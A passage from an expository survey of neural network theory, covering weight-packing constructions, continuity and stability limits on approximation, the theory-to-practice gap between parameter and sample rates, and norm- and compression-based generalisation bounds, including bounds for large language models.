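Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, calculated how large the weights become in one fixed-size construction. They divide the input space into cells and give each cell its own divisor. The Chinese remainder theorem supplies a single integer whose remainders encode the values in all the cells. For a target with d inputs and bounded slope, and an error of ε, their bound on the number of binary digits is of order ε^(−2d)·log(1/ε). With one input, an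 error of 0.01 and constants set to 1, that is about 66,000 binary digits, compared with 700 for writing out 100 values at 7 binary digits each.

For these networks, the number of parameters does not indicate how hard a target is to learn. With ten inputs and a billion examples, the N/M formula gives an estimation error of about 0.0013 for every continuous target, while the minimax rate for targets with s = 1 is about 0.03. The formula cannot be right here, even allowing for constants, because at a fixed N its error falls as 1/M, which is faster than the minimax rate.

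It fails for the same reason that the usual bound fails for networks that memorise random labels. A universal network of fixed size can also fit any labels, and it can do so on any number of distinct inputs. The VC dimension measures this capacity as the largest number of inputs to which a class of networks can assign every possible pattern of two labels. It is infinite for fixed-size universal networks, but at most of order N² for ReLU networks with N parameters.

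### Weights that depend continuously on the target

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli studied the first condition in 1989. They required the weights to depend continuously on the target, so that a small enough change in the target changes the weights only slightly. The packed weight θ breaks this condition because a digit changes, and θ jumps, when the distance at one speed rises past a rounding threshold.

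They proved that with N continuously chosen weights, the largest error over all targets of smoothness s cannot fall faster than N^(−s/d). One can prove this using a theorem of Borsuk, which *Lipschitz widths* (2021) applies in a similar way:

1. Divide the input space into N + 1 cells and put a bump in each, as high as smoothness s allows. The cells are about N^(−1/d) wide, so the bumps are about N^(−s/d) high.
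2. Multiply each bump by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one multiplier equal to 1 or −1, and add them up. The resulting targets form a closed N-dimensional surface, like the surface of a cube.
3. By Borsuk's theorem, any continuous choice of N weights gives the same weights to some pair of opposite targets, f and −f. (When N = 1 the surface is a loop. For the same reason, two opposite points on the equator always have the same temperature.)
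4. The network therefore computes the same function for f and −f, although they differ by twice the height of a bump somewhere. It must miss at least one of them by the height of a bump.

The proof makes no assumption about the architecture. The square of this limit is N^(−2s/d), the approximation rate in the classical sizing rule. That rule is therefore the best possible for continuously chosen weights, if one judges the error at every input.

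*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) showed that ReLU networks can approximate targets with bounded slope (s = 1) at the rate N^(−2/d) if their weights need not change continuously with the target. This exponent is twice the one for continuously changing weights, and no ReLU network can achieve a better rate. The networks that reach it have constant width and depth proportional to N.

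About half the weights record the target on a coarse grid of roughly N points. The network then corrects the remaining error on a finer grid of roughly N² points. From one fine point to the next, the rounded correction rises or falls by one unit or stays the same, so one base-3 digit can record the change. One weight per coarse cell holds about N of these digits, and the deep part of the network reads them one at a time. With ten inputs, an error of 0.1 and constants set to 1, this takes 100,000 weights instead of 10 billion.

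*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) extended the doubled exponent to every s while keeping the weights bounded. Reading binary digits is hard for a ReLU network because numbers such as 0.0111 and 0.1000 are close together but have different first digits. With m digits, the network needs a slope of at least 2^m to tell such numbers apart. Nagler's construction builds on an earlier solution, which writes the 0s and 1s as base-3 digits and never uses the digit 2. Numbers that start with 0 then lie between 0 and 1/6, and numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/3 and 1/2, so a slope of 6 is enough for any number of digits.

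But a weight of bounded size can still need many digits. Each reading step triples any error in the stored number, so m steps multiply the error by 3^m. Nagler's weights must also jump as the target changes, because their approximation rate exceeds the limit for continuously chosen weights. *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks*, a 2019 paper, points out that such weights cannot achieve even a logarithmic improvement on that limit.

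### A limit on how steeply things can change

A continuous function can be arbitrarily steep, so continuity still allows extreme sensitivity to small errors. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (Cohen, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes a Lipschitz condition in both directions. For a fixed constant γ, if two targets differ by δ, their weights may differ by at most γδ, and if two sets of weights differ by δ, the functions they produce may differ by at most γδ. The first requirement limits the effect of errors in the data, and the second limits the effect of errors in computing or storing the weights.

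Some simple networks satisfy both. Suppose the engineer knows that the slope of her target is at most K and has exact values y_m at fixed speeds x_m. She can predict

½·[min over m of (y_m + K|x − x_m|) + max over m of (y_m − K|x − x_m|)].

*A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) shows how to write a more general version of this formula as a ReLU network. Its error falls like N^(−1/d), which matches the limit for continuous choices when s = 1. If every y_m changes by at most δ, every prediction also changes by at most δ, which gives γ = 1 when differences are measured by their largest value.

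Cohen and colleagues also linked stable weights to bits. Let ε_n be the smallest error that a list of 2^n functions can guarantee for every target in some class, which is the best one can do with n bits. If error means root-mean-square error, 26n weights with γ = 2 can always achieve an error of at most 3ε_n. Conversely, if the error with N stable weights falls like N^(−r), then ε_n must fall at least as fast as n^(−r). A stable weight is therefore worth roughly a constant number of bits, which is not true of a weight that is merely continuous.

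The result provides a benchmark but not a training method. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) notes that the best stable choice of weights can be difficult or even infeasible to compute, for example in a neural network.

### Counting bits instead of weights

In 2019, Bölcskei, Grohs, Kutyniok and Petersen limited the number of bits per weight directly, letting it grow only like the logarithm of the network's size. With b bits per weight, N weights in a given architecture can produce at most 2^(Nb) different functions. Approximating every target of smoothness s to within ε takes about 2^(ε^(−d/s)) functions, ignoring constants, so the total number of bits, Nb, must be at least about ε^(−d/s).

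This removes the apparent advantage of the networks that pack digits. For s = 1, ten inputs and an error of 0.1, with constants set to 1 and no distinction between binary and other digits:

| Method | Weights | Digits per weight | Total digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per grid point | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion |
| Very deep ReLU network | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Fixed-size universal network | 1.26 million | at least 8,000 on average | at least 10 billion |

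Finite precision also makes the capacity finite. Under squared loss, the estimation error for a class of 2^B functions is at most about B/M, so the classical balance works with the number of bits B in place of N. With 100,000 examples, ten inputs and s = 2, the balance sets B at about 3,700. The engineer could spread these bits over a few thousand weights or, in a very deep network, put about 60 bits in each of 60 weights.

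Nagler's regression theorem makes this balance rigorous. It measures capacity by the number of functions needed to approximate every network in the class. This number is infinite for ReLU networks with unbounded weights. With the capacity set to order M^(d/(2s+d)), networks that come close enough to minimising the empirical risk attain the minimax rate. The theorem allows many combinations of width and depth, so the sizing rule still applies to information but does not fix the number of parameters.

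### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

A stable and accurate network may exist even when no algorithm can find it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved this in 2022 in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, for problems such as reconstructing an image from a limited number of measurements. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which suitable networks exist, but no algorithm can compute one correct to K digits with probability above 1/2. For these problems, an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits only with unlimited training data, but can reach K − 2 digits with a limited number of examples.

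The obstacle is that an algorithm can read real numbers only to finite precision. Suppose it must minimise |u| + |v| subject to au + v = 1, where a is close to 1. If a is slightly above 1, the answer is u = 1/a and v = 0. If a is slightly below 1, the answer is u = 0 and v = 1. When a is exactly 1, both answers are correct, and the algorithm must give one after reading finitely many digits. It would then give the same answer for some values of a just above 1 and some just below, and that answer would be badly wrong on at least one side.

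These worst cases show that proving a network exists does not guarantee a method for training it, even when the network is stable and computing time is unlimited. Theorists built them to defeat every algorithm, so they do not show that ordinary training problems are impossible.

### Whether gradient descent meets the conditions

Gradient descent satisfies the continuity condition when the inputs, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the number of steps are fixed, the activation function is smooth, and the labels have no noise. Each step then depends continuously on the current weights and the labels, so the final weights depend continuously on the target. By the 1989 theorem, this procedure cannot guarantee an error that falls faster than N^(−s/d) for every target of smoothness s.

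It may still do better on particular targets, and the hard targets may differ from one random initialisation to another. The argument also does not cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the kinks, or cases where an engineer chooses when to stop training by comparing errors on held-out data.

The Lipschitz condition is harder to meet. Where the loss curves downwards with curvature −H, a step with learning rate η multiplies a small difference between two sets of weights by 1 + ηH. If ηH is 0.01, a thousand such steps multiply the difference by about 21,000. In least squares the loss never curves downwards, so with a small enough learning rate the steps do not magnify differences.

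Gradient descent would also struggle to find a packed weight like θ. As θ runs from 0 to 1, the prediction at speed 0.9 rises from 0 to 1 and drops back 10²⁷ times. The gradient gives the direction to move within the current rise, but it doesn't identify which of the 10²⁷ rises also gives the right values at the other nine speeds.

Weights on a computer already have finite precision, since each is usually stored in 64 bits or fewer. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, enough for five of the ten braking distances. Fan and colleagues report that Wang and co-authors (2025) found that a fixed-size universal network can be trained in practice. If the network used ordinary precision, it cannot have succeeded by packing thousands of digits into a weight.

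But limiting weights to ordinary precision does not explain why large networks predict well. At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network that memorised random labels has about 53 million bits, or more than 1,000 per training image, which is too many for the B/M bound to be useful.

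## How many samples an approximation rate costs

A network may have few weights, all of ordinary precision, and still take many examples to find. Suppose the engineer's brakes have a fault that lengthens the braking distance only in a band of speeds one-thousandth as wide as the whole range. Three ReLU units can describe the fault, and ten binary digits can specify where it is. But a test at a random speed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the band, so she should expect to need about 1,000 tests to find the fault.

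Theorists distinguish two rates. If the best network with N parameters has an error of about N^(−α), then α is the parameter rate. If the best method for learning from M examples can guarantee an error of about M^(−β), then β is the sample rate. Both usually refer to the L^p error, which is the p-th root of the average of |g(x) − f(x)|^p over all inputs x, where g(x) is the prediction and f(x) is the true value. With p = 2 this is the root-mean-square error, and as p grows it approaches the largest error at any input, called the uniform error. The labels in this theory have no noise.

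Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, found that trained networks often fell far short of the accuracy possible according to approximation theory. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, then proved that, for a broad class of targets, even if the approximation error falls quickly as parameters are added, no method can make the error fall equally quickly as samples are added.

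### Where the two rates agree

Polynomials have no such gap. For targets with s bounded derivatives, their parameter rate is s/d, like that of the waves in the classical sizing rule. Their sample rate is also s/d, which is an old result.

The rates agree because a smooth function that is zero at all M sample points can rise only to about M^(−s/d) between them.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, note that the rates also agree for some kernel methods. These methods typically centre a copy of a fixed function on each sample and take a weighted sum of the copies, so they have one coefficient per sample. The same count may not hold for neural networks, where N samples may not be enough to determine N weights.

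### A bump between the samples

Grohs and Voigtlaender consider every target that, for each N, lies within N^(−α) of some ReLU network with at most N nonzero weights. They also limit the number of layers and the size of the weights. Their argument, with a simplification that Grohs and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

1. Build a bump. With one input, three ReLU units make a triangle of height 1 centred at a: [max(0, x − a + w) − 2·max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − w)]/w. With d inputs, make one triangle per input, add them up, subtract d − 1 and apply another ReLU. The result is positive only inside a small cube, because all d triangles must be positive at once.
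2. Hide it. Centre a cube of side ½·M^(−1/d) on each of the M samples. Together these cubes fill at most half of the input space, so a bump of the same width, placed at random, has at least an even chance of missing every sample.
3. Flip it. When the bump misses every sample, the learner sees only zeros, whether the target is the bump or its negative. It must return the same prediction for both, so for at least one of them its error is no smaller than the bump itself.

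The limit for continuously chosen weights also comes from comparing a target with its negative, but the argument here doesn't require the weights to be chosen continuously. It applies to every method that learns from point values, including those that choose samples at random or based on earlier results. Measuring the target's slope at each sample would not help either, because a bump that misses the samples has zero slope there.

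### How large the bump can be

The class limits the height of the bump, because a tall, narrow bump is steep and steepness costs weights. Suppose no weight exceeds 1 in size and the networks have at most L layers of weights. With n weights, the slope can then reach about n^⌊L/2⌋, where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. A bump of height H and width w therefore needs about n weights, where n^⌊L/2⌋ = H/w. Smaller networks may be unable to do better than predict zero, which misses the bump by H, so H must be no more than about n^(−α). Solving the two conditions gives

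H = w^(α/(α+⌊L/2⌋)).

The width is about M^(−1/d), and the bump occupies about 1/M of the input space, which multiplies its L^p size by M^(−1/p). Grohs and colleagues therefore prove that, for networks with at least three layers of weights, the sample rate is at most

1/p + (1/d)·α/(α+⌊L/2⌋).

The sample rate given by this formula is always below 1/p + 1/d, however high the parameter rate. For the uniform error, 1/p is zero, so the sample rate is below 1/d. Grohs and Voigtlaender had already shown that the formula gives the exact rate for the uniform error. They had also shown that this rate drops to zero if the number of layers is unlimited, a case in which they call the word "gap" a "vast understatement".

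For the root-mean-square error, the earlier upper limit on the rate was as high as 3/2, while the newer one is 1/2 + 1/d. The earlier researchers also proved that for large α some method almost achieves a rate of 1/2, though it may take impractically long to run. With many inputs, the range of possible rates is therefore narrow, but nobody knows the exact rate.

### Four parameters and 100,000 samples

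Take ten inputs, a parameter rate of 5 and a target error of 0.001, and set all constants to 1. The rates then give:

| Quantity | Rate | Number required |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5 | 4 |
| Samples, if the two rates agreed | 5 | 4 |
| Samples for the root-mean-square error, 2021 bound | at most 3/2 | at least 100 |
| Samples for the root-mean-square error, 2025 bound | at most 0.6 | at least 100,000 |
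| Samples for the uniform error | at most 0.1 | at least 10³⁰ |

The constants greatly affect the number of parameters and samples needed. A single bump with ten inputs takes about 90 weights, so 4 parameters is far too few for any target with a sizeable bump. The bump in the proof also fills only about 1/3,600,000 of its cube (one with steeper sides would fill more), which makes the proven minimum number of samples much smaller than 100,000. The rates do establish how quickly both numbers grow. Halving the target error increases the number of parameters by about 15% but more than triples the number of samples.

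For the root-mean-square error, this weakens the classical balancing rule less than it may seem, because the rule already required many samples to deal with noise. With a parameter rate of α, the rule gives a root-mean-square error of M^(−α/(2α+1)), which never falls faster than M^(−1/2). In the example, it gives 4 parameters and about 4 million noisy samples. The new result is that removing the noise does not reduce the number of samples needed to one per parameter.

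The gap between approximation and sampling remains even when descriptions are measured in bits. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that a description of B bits can specify any target in their class with an error that falls at least about as fast as B^(−α). However, point samples are a poor way to find that description.

### When the input is a whole function

The engineer might want to predict braking distance from the road's grip at every point ahead of the car. Her input would then be a function rather than a list of d numbers. Operator learning addresses such problems, often to replace slow simulations of physical systems. A deep operator network, for example, takes a finite number of measurements of the input function and passes them to an ordinary network.

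Grohs and colleagues extend their bound to these networks and to a family that includes the Fourier neural operator, a popular design based on averages over the input function. The number of measurements has no upper limit, so the learning problem contains bump problems of every dimension d. This removes the 1/d term and leaves a sample rate of at most 1/p. With constants set to 1, a root-mean-square error (p = 2) of 0.001 requires at least a million samples, each of which may require a full simulation. For the uniform error the rate is zero, so the guaranteed error cannot fall as a power of the number of samples M.

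These results assume that the input functions vary in infinitely many independent ways, and they don't rule out slow improvement as samples are added. Grohs and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for Fourier neural operators and the root-mean-square error, any positive parameter rate implies some positive sample rate. They conclude that the information in the samples, rather than the expressive power of the model, limits accuracy. They suggest this may be why experiments often show clear sample rates but rarely match the parameter rates in the theory.

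### What trained networks achieved

Adcock and Dexter's experiments came before these proofs and tested something slightly different. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with up to 20 hidden layers on exact values of known functions, usually at no more than about 1,000 random points. They used Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, and repeated each test on 20 sets of points.

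For comparison, they used compressed sensing, a method that looks for a combination of a few simple functions that fits the data. Here it had about 3,000 polynomials to choose from, so it too had more coefficients than samples. Among the combinations that fitted the data closely, it chose the one with the smallest weighted sum of absolute coefficients, where polynomials of higher degree carried more weight. The results were:

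| Target function | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| log(sin(10x) + 2) + sin(x) | 1 | Larger networks rivalled compressed sensing |
| log(sin(100x) + 2) + sin(10x) | 1 | Both did worse; a 20-layer network drew level at about 700 samples |
| exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64) | 8 | Networks reached at most 3 correct digits, compressed sensing nearly 8 |
| A less smooth function that varies much faster in some inputs than others | 8 | Networks had an error of about 0.004, compressed sensing about 0.02 |
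| 1 if the inputs add up to at least 0, otherwise 0 | 2 or 4 | Networks reached at most 2 correct digits; compressed sensing did not converge |

The third target is extremely smooth, and in theory small networks can approximate it very well, but the trained networks did very badly on it. Hidden bumps cannot explain this, because the samples contained enough information for compressed sensing, which assumed smoothness, to reach nearly 8 digits of accuracy from the same kind of data.

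The stopping criterion may be part of the reason. In single precision, which stores about 7 digits, Adcock and Dexter stopped training once the mean squared training loss reached 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is a root-mean-square error of about 0.0007, or only about 3 correct digits. On a few problems they used double precision and continued to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the networks were still typically accurate to no more than 4 digits. By then the networks fitted the samples almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining error lay between the samples.

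Compressed sensing also had some help. The researchers set its tolerance for misfit using the target's true coefficients, which would be unknown in practice.

The step function in the last row points to a failure of optimisation. When the step depends on one input, a ReLU network with five nonzero weights can approximate it with a root-mean-square error of √ε, using weights as large as 1/ε. An error of 0.001 therefore needs weights of about a million. The trained weights never grew large enough for high accuracy. Adcock and Dexter suggest that the weights started too close to zero and the learning rate shrank too quickly for training to reach such values.

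Contrary to the classical rule, the best networks on the smooth function of eight inputs had roughly as many parameters as samples, or more, with counts between 1,000 and 100,000. Increasing width and depth together eventually made the results worse. On one target with a single input, networks with 20 layers of 800 units produced large spikes between samples even though their training loss was very small.

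### Guarantees that include the training data

Adcock and Dexter also proved what they call a practical existence theorem. It specifies an architecture, a training objective and a sufficient number of samples, so it bounds the error of the network that training is meant to produce. The target functions must be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near every point. An analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere, so the targets cannot have hidden bumps.

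The construction turns compressed sensing into a neural network:

1. Choose a large set of polynomials, and build hidden layers that approximate each of them. Keep the weights of these layers fixed.
2. Give each polynomial one output weight. These are the only weights that training may change.
3. Minimise the root-mean-square training error plus a weighted sum of the absolute output weights, with heavier penalties for higher-degree polynomials.

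The objective is convex. With high probability over the choice of samples, any minimiser has uniform error at most C·exp(−γ·s^(1/d)), where s is about √M, up to logarithmic factors. For fixed d, this bound eventually decreases faster than any inverse power of M.

But with many inputs, the guarantee can be weak at realistic sample sizes. Suppose there are eight inputs and the target remains analytic a moderate distance beyond the input range (ρ = e in every input, in the theorem's notation). Then γ is at most about 0.42, and guaranteeing an error of 0.001 takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples, assuming C = 1 and ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressed sensing did much better than that on the smooth eight-input target with about 1,000 samples, so the bound is a poor guide to how many samples an easy target needs.

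Adcock and Dexter do not claim that their network is practical, and they expect it to do no better than compressed sensing. Like compressed sensing, it would also do poorly on step functions, whereas ordinary networks can at least approximate both smooth and discontinuous targets.

Later theorems cover more target functions. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) gives one for analytic functions of infinitely many variables, using networks with the smooth activation function tanh. Its bound on the network width for M samples is a constant times M^(3+log₂M), or about 10³⁹ for 1,000 samples if the constant is 1. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) treats functions of up to three variables that are close to combinations of a limited range of frequencies. For these functions, the number of samples grows as a power of the number of basis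 functions, apart from a logarithmic factor.

*Deep Neural Networks Are Effective At Learning High-Dimensional Hilbert-Valued Functions* (2020) proves a similar theorem for targets whose outputs may be functions. In its numerical example, a much shallower network with a simpler loss outperformed the best existing methods. The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not explain why standard training succeeds.

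### Whether real targets hide bumps

The proofs of the gap concern the worst target in a very large class. Grohs and Voigtlaender say that their conclusions apply when the modeller knows only that networks approximate the target well. An engineer usually knows more. If physical reasoning rules out sudden changes in braking distance, she can ignore most of the bumps in the proof.

Many scientific problems also have fewer relevant inputs than they appear to. In *Learning High-Dimensional Parametric Maps via Reduced Basis Adaptive Residual Networks*, O'Leary-Roseberry, Du and colleagues (2021) compressed the inputs or outputs of physical models to a few important combinations before training networks. For the problem of predicting the best wing shape from design requirements, they reduced the number of outputs by 95%, and their network outperformed fully connected ones with far more weights.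 They report high accuracy from limited data, but they did not set out to measure how quickly error falls as the number of samples grows.

Compression lowers the sample bound from the bump argument. If ten inputs matter only through two known combinations, d falls from 10 to 2 and the bound for an error of 0.001 drops from 100,000 samples to 1,000. The 1/p term remains because samples can still miss a narrow bump in two dimensions.

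However, smoothness may not be the right way to describe realistic targets. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that bounds based on smoothness fail to predict which functions networks approximate easily. It proposes a measure based on computational complexity instead, but uses it to predict network size, not the number of samples.

Grohs and Voigtlaender show that weight decay does not remove the gap, and neither does limiting depth if the limit still allows three layers of weights. Grohs and colleagues expect the gap to remain with noisy samples and with a limit on the target's slope. But no proof yet covers smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many operator-learning models use instead of ReLU. It is also unknown whether the same bounds hold when each measurement covers a region, such as the average braking distance over a range of speeds, because such a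 measurement could detect a bump that every point sample misses.

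## Measuring capacity by weight size, and assuming structure in the target

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much data a network needs, whether the network is very large or stores its information in a few weights. Two proposals keep the split between approximation and sampling error but change what the modeller balances. One measures capacity by the size of the weights, and the other assumes that the target is made up of functions that each depend on only a few variables.

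### Small weights in networks of any width

Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 that a classifier with small weights can generalise well however many units it has. He considered sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, in which the absolute weights of each unit add up to at most A. The share of new cases that such a network gets wrong is at most an estimate based on its training error, plus a term of order

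A³·√(log d / M),

ignoring logarithms of A and M. With ten inputs, 100,000 examples and constants set to 1, this term is about 0.04 when A = 2, whether the network has a hundred units or a billion. When A = 10 it is 4.8, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, combined a bound of this kind with an approximation guarantee. They measured a ReLU network with one hidden layer by its path norm. Each hidden unit contributes the sum of the absolute values of its inner weights and constant, multiplied by the absolute value of its output coefficient, and the path norm is the total over all units.

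A wide network doesn't necessarily have a large path norm. In the braking example, x² is the average of 2·max(0, x − t) over all thresholds t between 0 and 1. A network of n units can approximate this average by placing its thresholds at the midpoints of n equal intervals and giving each unit a coefficient of 2/n. A unit with threshold t then adds (2/n)(1 + t) to the path norm, so the total is 3 for every n.

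A target's Barron norm, γ, is roughly the smallest path norm at which networks can get arbitrarily close to the target as they grow wider. For x², it is at most 3. Targets with a finite Barron norm form Barron space, which *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (2024) describes as the largest space that these networks can approximate efficiently with controlled weights.

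E and colleagues' proof has three steps:

1. Draw n units at random, as in Barron's proof. The average draw has a squared error of at most γ²/n and a path norm of at most γ. At least two-thirds of draws have no more than three times this error, and at least half have no more than twice this norm. Since these shares add up to more than 1, some network satisfies both limits.
2. Bound the estimation error. A network with path norm Q computes Q times a weighted average of units of norm 1, some with their signs reversed. An average cannot match random noise better than the best single unit in it, so extra units do not help the network to fit noise. The gap between empirical and true risk is therefore at most about Q·√(log d / M), whatever the width.
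3. Train by minimising the empirical risk plus λ times the path norm. The network from step 1 has a small penalised loss, and the minimiser's penalised loss is no larger, so its path norm is also under control.

The table compares the result with Barron's 1994 bound for ten inputs and 100,000 examples, with C, γ and all constants set to 1:

| Hidden units | Approximation error | Estimation error, Barron | Estimation error, E and colleagues |
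|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 115 | 0.055 |

Barron's bound on the total error is lowest at about 30 units. The newer bound keeps falling towards 0.055 as units are added, so it gives the modeller no reason to limit the width. She has to choose λ instead, but when the data have no noise, the theorem gives a sufficient value that depends only on d and M.

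The true constants are much larger than 1. For noise-free braking distances and a path norm of 3, the main term in the bound on the gap is about 27/√M. With 100 records the term is 2.7, but the loss (half the squared error) cannot exceed 0.5. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 7 million records.

The rates are more informative than the constants. When the target is a single ReLU unit, γ is 1, but a kernel method that spreads its units evenly in advance would need an infinite norm. E and colleagues trained neural networks and the kernel method on such targets. The networks' error fell slightly faster than 1/M with 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs. The kernel method's error fell as M^(−0.50) with 10 inputs and only as M^(−0.14) with 1,000.

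### Balancing the norm instead of the width

For deeper networks, Jiao and colleagues review bounds based on a norm product, K, which limits how steeply the network's output can change. To compute K, one adds up the absolute values of each unit's weights, including its constant, takes the largest sum in each layer, and multiplies these largest sums together. Any of them below 1 in a hidden layer counts as 1.

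For ReLU networks with L layers of weights, the estimation error is at most about K·√(L + log d)/√M. The width does not appear. For a target of smoothness s, the squared approximation error falls like K^(−2s/(d+1)), provided that the network is wide enough. With the depth fixed, setting the two equal gives

K ≈ M^((d+1)/(2(d+1+2s))), with an error of about M^(−s/(d+1+2s)).

The trade-off therefore remains, but it determines the norm. With 100,000 examples, ten inputs, s = 2 and constants set to 1, K is about 68. The width must also be at least about 68, and any larger width has the same guarantee.

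The guaranteed error is about 0.2, compared with 0.04 from the classical rule. The difference comes partly from a coarse estimation bound in the proof. Jiao and colleagues note that Yang and Zhou used sharper tools to reach the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for norm-limited networks with one hidden layer and targets with s below (d+3)/2.

Jiao and colleagues also measured how the norm product changes with width in trained networks. They trained tanh networks with two hidden layers to solve a differential equation on a square, increasing the width from 16 to 512 units, with ten networks at each width. The parameter count grew by a factor of 785.5, from 337 to 264,705, and passed the number of training points, 16,896. The median norm product grew by a factor of only 3.83, while the median error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%.

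The norm product was thus a better guide to the error than the parameter count, but still not a good one, because it rose almost fourfold while the error fell by a factor of 13. The problem was also easy, like the one for the parallel networks.

### Norm bounds that grow with the data

Norm control helps only if trained networks have small norms, and without a penalty they often do not. E and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, and to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The last column below shows the quantity that controls their estimation bound:

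| Task | Examples | Penalty | Test accuracy | Path norm / √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | No | 84.5% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Yes | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| Digits | 60,000 | No | 98.8% | 58 |
| Digits | 60,000 | Yes | 97.8% | 0.27 |

The penalty made the bound hundreds of times smaller and barely changed the accuracy. It also kept the path norm almost constant as the width grew, whereas the path norm increased without the penalty. But with the theorem's constants, even the value of 0.14 gives a bound of about 2.3 on a loss that cannot exceed 0.5. E and colleagues call their reliance on a penalty the "most unsatisfactory aspect" of the result, because practitioners usually train without one.

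Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a more serious problem. They trained five-layer networks on increasing numbers M of MNIST digits, with no regularisation penalty and one example per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a wide margin. As M grew, the test error fell like M^(−0.43), but the weights moved further from their starting values and two leading norm-based bounds rose like M^0.68. The problem was less severe when each step used more examples.

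### Why narrowing the class may not help

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that leaving out functions that training never returns can fail to fix such bounds, even for a linear classifier. In their example, each label y is 1 or −1, a few input coordinates carry the label, and D others contain only noise.

With M = 100 and D = 1,000,000, one gradient step from zero gives a classifier whose output on a new input is 4y plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the classifier is almost never wrong. On a training example, the noise coordinates match what the classifier has memorised and add about 32y, for a total of about 36y.

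If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the output becomes 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed dataset was just as likely to arise as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

This rules out a useful bound from uniform convergence, which requires every function in the class to have close empirical and true errors on all but a small share of possible datasets. Whichever datasets are excluded, some dataset and its reversed version both remain. The function learned from one has almost no true error but an empirical error of 1 on the other. The best possible bound is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only functions that training returns and all of them predict almost perfectly.

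Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The network classified new points well, but failed completely on the training points after they moved each one to the other sphere and switched its label.

The argument covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The argument also does not contradict the identity. The estimation error in the linear example is tiny, but uniform convergence cannot prove that it is.

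### Bounding a simpler model

In the linear example, deleting the weights on the noise coordinates leaves a classifier with few parameters, little error and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter show that no uniform-convergence argument can extend this bound to the original classifier. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) get round this by bounding the error of a simpler surrogate and measuring how often it disagrees with the original on new, unlabelled inputs. In the linear example, the two classifiers would almost always agree.

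This method applies to the original network without changing its training. By contrast, Bazinet and colleagues list norm-based bounds as computable but vacuous, meaning no better than a trivial guarantee. The method is most useful when labels are expensive, because an engineer with enough labelled held-out data can estimate the error directly.

A simpler model can also be a compressed copy of the original. If a code fixed in advance describes the copy in B bits, then with high probability the copy's risk is at most its training loss plus a term of order √(B/M). Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. Because they counted each document as one example, they had to compress the models so severely that the one with the best bound wrote ungrammatical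 text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens (words or pieces of words) instead, which gave them far more examples. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof treats each one as a random draw given the text before it. Using 1.2 trillion tokens and LLaMA2 models stored at 2 bits per weight, they bounded the loss at 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.97 for random guessing.

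The larger model has the worse bound because it takes about ten times as many bits to describe, while the number of tokens is the same. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lets the data grow with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Its bound also accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the bound allows the loss on new tokens to be up to 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats.

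At a fixed number of bits per parameter, the two largest terms in this bound do not shrink with scale. Finzi and colleagues therefore estimated from the training curve how much information a model had absorbed. The estimate grew roughly like the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per token fell as models grew. But they did not provide a practical way to encode the model in that many bits.

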